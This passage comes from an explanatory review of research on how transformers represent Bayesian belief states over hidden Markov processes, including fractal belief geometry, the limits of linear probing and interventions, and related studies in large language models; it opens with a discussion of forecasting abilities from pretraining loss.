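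It is also unclear whether the loss curve is smooth. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and less than six months at the later one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the set of test code is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the change in rate is an artefact of measurement. Broader indices of ability show no matching change, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the mismatch, METR, the research group where Cotra and Denain work, hypothesises that models may differ in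 how well they use long answers.

Even with a reliable loss curve, forecasters would need a second curve relating loss to particular abilities. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but that range does not identify what they will be. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. In the skill-unit model, this is difficult because a rare skill hardly affects the overall loss. To predict when the skill will appear, a forecaster would have to identify the few tokens that depend on it before any model can get them right, and then track the loss on those tokens.

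## Belief states inside transformers

Krakauer and colleagues would accept emergence in a language model only on evidence from inside the network, but for most abilities nobody knows what to look for. Computational mechanics gives researchers something specific to look for. Its optimality theorems imply that an ideal predictor must distinguish any two pasts that lead to different predictions. Researchers can calculate these distinctions for a known process and then check whether a trained network makes them.

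### Updating a belief

Suppose that a hidden Markov model generates a text, emitting one token each time it moves between hidden states, and that an observer who knows its probabilities keeps a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that transformers would keep track of such beliefs. If $\eta$ is the present belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after token $x$ it becomes

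$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the model, starting in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the total probability of $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.

One example is the zero-one-random process, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Its hidden states are $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, named after what the process will emit next. At first the observer gives each a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. $S_0$ cannot emit a 1. $S_1$ always emits a 1, and the process then moves to $S_R$, so $S_R$ gets a weight of 1/3. $S_R$ emits a 1 half the time, and the process then moves to $S_0$, so $S_0$ gets a weight of 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a belief of 2/3 in $S_R$ and 1/3 in $S_0$. If the next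 token is also 1, it must be the random bit, so the observer knows the process is now in $S_0$.

| Tokens so far | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same forecast for the next token but represent different beliefs. If a 0 comes next, the token after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A predictor that treated the two pasts as the same would predict the next token equally well but go wrong on the one after it. Training on the next token alone can therefore favour a network that keeps information about the whole future.

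A recurrent network carries its past forward only in its current state, so that state must contain everything relevant to the future. This argument does not apply to transformers, which can look back at every earlier token at each step. Shai and colleagues therefore hypothesise, rather than prove, that the belief state is present somewhere in a transformer's layers at each position.

### Why the beliefs can form a fractal

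In the zero-one-random process, the observer soon becomes certain of the hidden state, and only seven belief states ever occur. In another process, Mess3, the observer never becomes certain. Mess3 has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. Seeing one A raises the observer's belief in state A from 1/3 to 0.85, and seeing a second raises it to 0.975. If a B follows the first A instead, the belief is 0.36 in A, 0.59 in B and 0.05 in C.

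Each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Seeing an A moves every point by a fixed rule that squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted one near corner A. Seeing a B or C does the same near its own corner. The beliefs that can follow a long text ending in A are therefore a shrunken copy of the complete set of beliefs. The complete set consists of three such copies, each containing three smaller copies, and so on. If the copies leave gaps between them, the set is a fractal.

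### The fractal in a trained network

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from Mess3. For each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this list. Here the list had 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief for every possible input, then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that came closest to it. When plotted, these sums formed the fractal.

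To test whether the regression had created the pattern, the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and found that it also worked on the rest. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which left the target with the same fractal shape. When refitted to the shuffled beliefs, the regression put every input near the centre of the triangle, so the fitting had not created the original fractal.

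The fractal appeared gradually during training, becoming more accurate as the network's loss fell. The network came to compress everything that mattered for prediction in up to ten tokens into two independent numbers, with no sudden jump. This result comes from one small network, but it shows that a new internal organisation can develop gradually.

The Mess3 result could also have come from a network that represented only next-token probabilities, because in Mess3 those probabilities determine the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely followed the distances between the beliefs ($R^2=0.95$, where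 1 is a perfect fit), but not the distances between next-token forecasts ($R^2=0.31$).

In this case the regression needed the activations of all layers together. This fits the theory, since the last layer needs only the next-token forecast and can discard other distinctions. But combining layers also gives the regression more inputs, which makes a good fit easier. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task does not require the linear form that training finds.

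### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule works through a text one token at a time, because each belief depends on the one before. Attention processes all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 copes with this difference. Its attention step adds up a separate correction for each token:

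$$P(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\left[P(S_d\mid z_s)-P(S_d)\right].$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each bracket is the change in belief that would be justified if the observer had seen only $z_s$.

Older tokens matter less because the hidden state may have changed since. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a token's correction shrinks as $(1-3x)^n$ after $n$ steps. One of the networks learned a version of Mess3 with $x=0.15$, in which the emitted letter matches the state 60% of the time. The correction should therefore be multiplied by 0.55 at each step, and the measured attention weights shrank at that rate.

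The sum is only an approximation. It counts every A in a run as fresh evidence, although the earlier As had already made another A likely:

| As in a row | Sum of separate corrections | Exact belief in state A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Very many | 0.93 | 0.82 |

After the attention step, the network's activations formed a fractal that matched this sum instead of the exact beliefs. The feedforward layer then stretched and compressed the fractal into nearly the shape of the exact beliefs.

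The account also predicts that a token's correction should change sign at every step when $x$ exceeds 1/3, because the hidden state then changes so often that $1-3x$ is negative. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single set of them (called a head) cannot produce this pattern. Networks with one head performed worse on such processes, while those with two heads divided the positive and negative corrections between them. The formula fit less well when letters were very informative about the state, and Piotrowski and colleagues did not find an exact description of the final reshaping.

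### Keeping separate beliefs separate

A belief about a complicated world can take far fewer dimensions if the world consists of independent parts. Five independent hidden processes with three states each have $3^5=243$ joint states, so a joint belief about them takes 242 numbers. But because the processes are independent, an observer can track each one separately with two numbers, or ten in all, without losing any information.

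In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers hold separate beliefs about each hidden process or one joint belief about all of them. They combined the outputs of five hidden processes into single tokens numbered 0 to 431, so nothing in a token revealed that it had parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. By this measure, separate beliefs need 10 dimensions and a joint belief needs 135. The five beliefs also lay in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. Networks with 480 numbers per position gave similar results, although they had ample room for the joint belief.

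They then replaced some tokens with random ones. The observer cannot tell whether a token is genuine, so the beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded later if the noise was high. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for separate beliefs. Another possibility is that gradient descent learns separate beliefs first because they reduce the loss most early in training.

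*Transformers learn factored representations* covers processes that run side by side or influence each other in one direction. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that respond to each other. Each agent is a small random machine with a memory, and its outputs are the other agent's inputs. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that an observer who sees both agents' outputs can still track each agent separately. In a transformer trained on two such agents, linear regression recovered the beliefs about both with $R^2$ of at least 0.992. They then replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different text. This closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited prediction and the ideal prediction for the new belief, although such edits worked poorly on some other processes.

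As the number of agents grows, separate beliefs take far fewer numbers to represent than a joint belief. In a ring of five agents, separate beliefs take 40 numbers and a joint belief takes 59,048. For three to five agents, trained networks used the number of dimensions needed for separate beliefs, to within one.

Coarse-graining can undo these savings. When Ehrlich and colleagues removed one agent's outputs from the text, an ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because those outputs had kept the two beliefs independent. Trained networks went from 16 dimensions to 27 on average, more than the ideal observer in both cases, and the increase occurred in all ten comparisons. Leaving out variables can therefore make a process harder to predict, whereas the coarse-grainings that interest physicists make it easier.

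Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in a loop. Finding two separate beliefs in a network therefore does not show that two agents produced its data. Baltieri and colleagues add that a decoded state could be about an environment, an agent or both together, and that a state sufficient to predict one of these may not be sufficient to predict another.

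### Weighing evidence for a hidden cause

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested whether a network can apply Bayes' rule to a combination it was never trained on. They trained 45 transformers, each with about 4,000 weights, on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stood for a cause that was either plus or minus, and the other two stood for effects that each matched the cause with probability $p$. They used three sets of symbols, with $p$ equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For one set, training never required the network to predict the cause after seeing both effects.

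For $p=0.8$, one plus effect makes a plus cause 80% likely, two make it 94% likely, and a plus and a minus cancel out. Each effect raises or lowers the log-odds, $\ln[P/(1-P)]$, by the same amount, where $P$ is the probability of a plus cause, so two agreeing effects should shift the log-odds exactly twice as far as one.

The networks reached roughly this result in an odd way. Attention averaged the two effects, so two pluses contributed the same amount as one. However, a second effect also shrank other parts of the activation. The final layer normalisation then restored the activation to its standard size, which enlarged what remained, including the belief. In the set with the missing combination, the networks moved in the right direction, but two effects counted for less than twice as much as one.

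Mohammadpour and Franke also pushed the activations along the belief direction. The predictions for the cause and the upcoming effect changed together, nearly as Bayes' rule requires. A single change that produces two correct predictions is much better evidence than successful decoding. These networks contain something that works as a belief, though it is only approximately Bayesian.

### Decoding a belief does not show that the network uses it

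Fitting a regression to a network's activations in this way is called linear probing, and a good fit can reveal very little about what the network has learned. In one of Ehrlich and colleagues' experiments, probes recovered the beliefs with $R^2$ of at least 0.83 before training. Even random weights preserve some information about recent tokens, and recent tokens largely determine the belief. The relevant evidence is therefore how much the fit improves during training and the effect of changing the activations.

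In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) re-examined the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues trained in 2024. They decoded its belief states almost perfectly with ordinary regression. But when they moved the activations along the directions the regression had found, the network's predictions hardly changed.

The regression formula explains why. If the activations are described by uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

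$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance of the activations}+\lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights, which ordinary regression sets to zero. Suppose that one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, while another hardly varies, with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates. With $\lambda/n=0.01$, the weights become 0.495 and 0.099. Regression with such a penalty is called ridge regression.

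Emneby and colleagues compared both kinds with directions chosen directly for their effect on the network's output:

| How the directions were found | Error in decoding the belief | Error in the output after moving the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.21 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Chosen by effect on the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The most accurate decoder was by far the least reliable guide to what the network used. But the result also strengthens the original claim, because it shows that the network contains directions that control its predictions as a belief should, even though the first study's method would not have identified them. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by how well the interventions worked, but adjusting one number could hardly have produced this agreement if no such directions existed.

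### Large language models

The networks described so far learned from processes with a few hidden states. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available language models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models had to learn each process from the prompt, without any change to their weights. Their predictions improved over roughly the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the beliefs from the models' activations with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled and random beliefs gave very low values. Where beliefs should, in theory, contain more information than the next-token forecast, the activations also contained more than the forecast.

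Balcells and colleagues also replaced the probed part of the activations. Predictions stayed about as good as before when they substituted the correct belief but became much worse when they substituted an unrelated one, which suggests that the models use the information. But the study included only processes that the models predicted well, and some results were weaker or absent in the smallest model. The main model's predictions were typically only as good as those of a rule based on the last three to five letters, though its activations contained more information about the process than its output reflected.

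*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that the belief was easy to decode from the language model OLMo-2-1B, but that interventions failed even when they replaced the whole residual stream. Decoding therefore has to be checked separately in each model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found that inserting a typical belief representation into language models trained to make recommendations changed their recommendations, while a random vector had almost no effect. The change required a large intervention across many tokens, which suggests that these models spread the relevant information widely.

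Natural text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. A complete belief about them would also need far more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a language model could store it only in compressed form, perhaps as separate beliefs about separate parts. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity forms a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Of 13 candidates, five passed a test of whether position within the shape predicts the next token better than any single feature does. None of three randomly assembled groups passed.

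Levinson could test steering, which pushes the activations towards one corner of a shape, in only one of the five groups, because too few corners in the other four had a recognisable meaning. The tested group's corners seem to correspond to grammatical person, such as first or third person. It had the highest steering score of the eight candidates tested, 0.42, but a random group scored 0.36. It passed the prediction test only near the corners. In the interior, where a belief would be divided between possibilities, a single feature predicted better. Levinson regards the results as preliminary, and confirming them would require natural texts in which researchers can reliably identify the hidden states.
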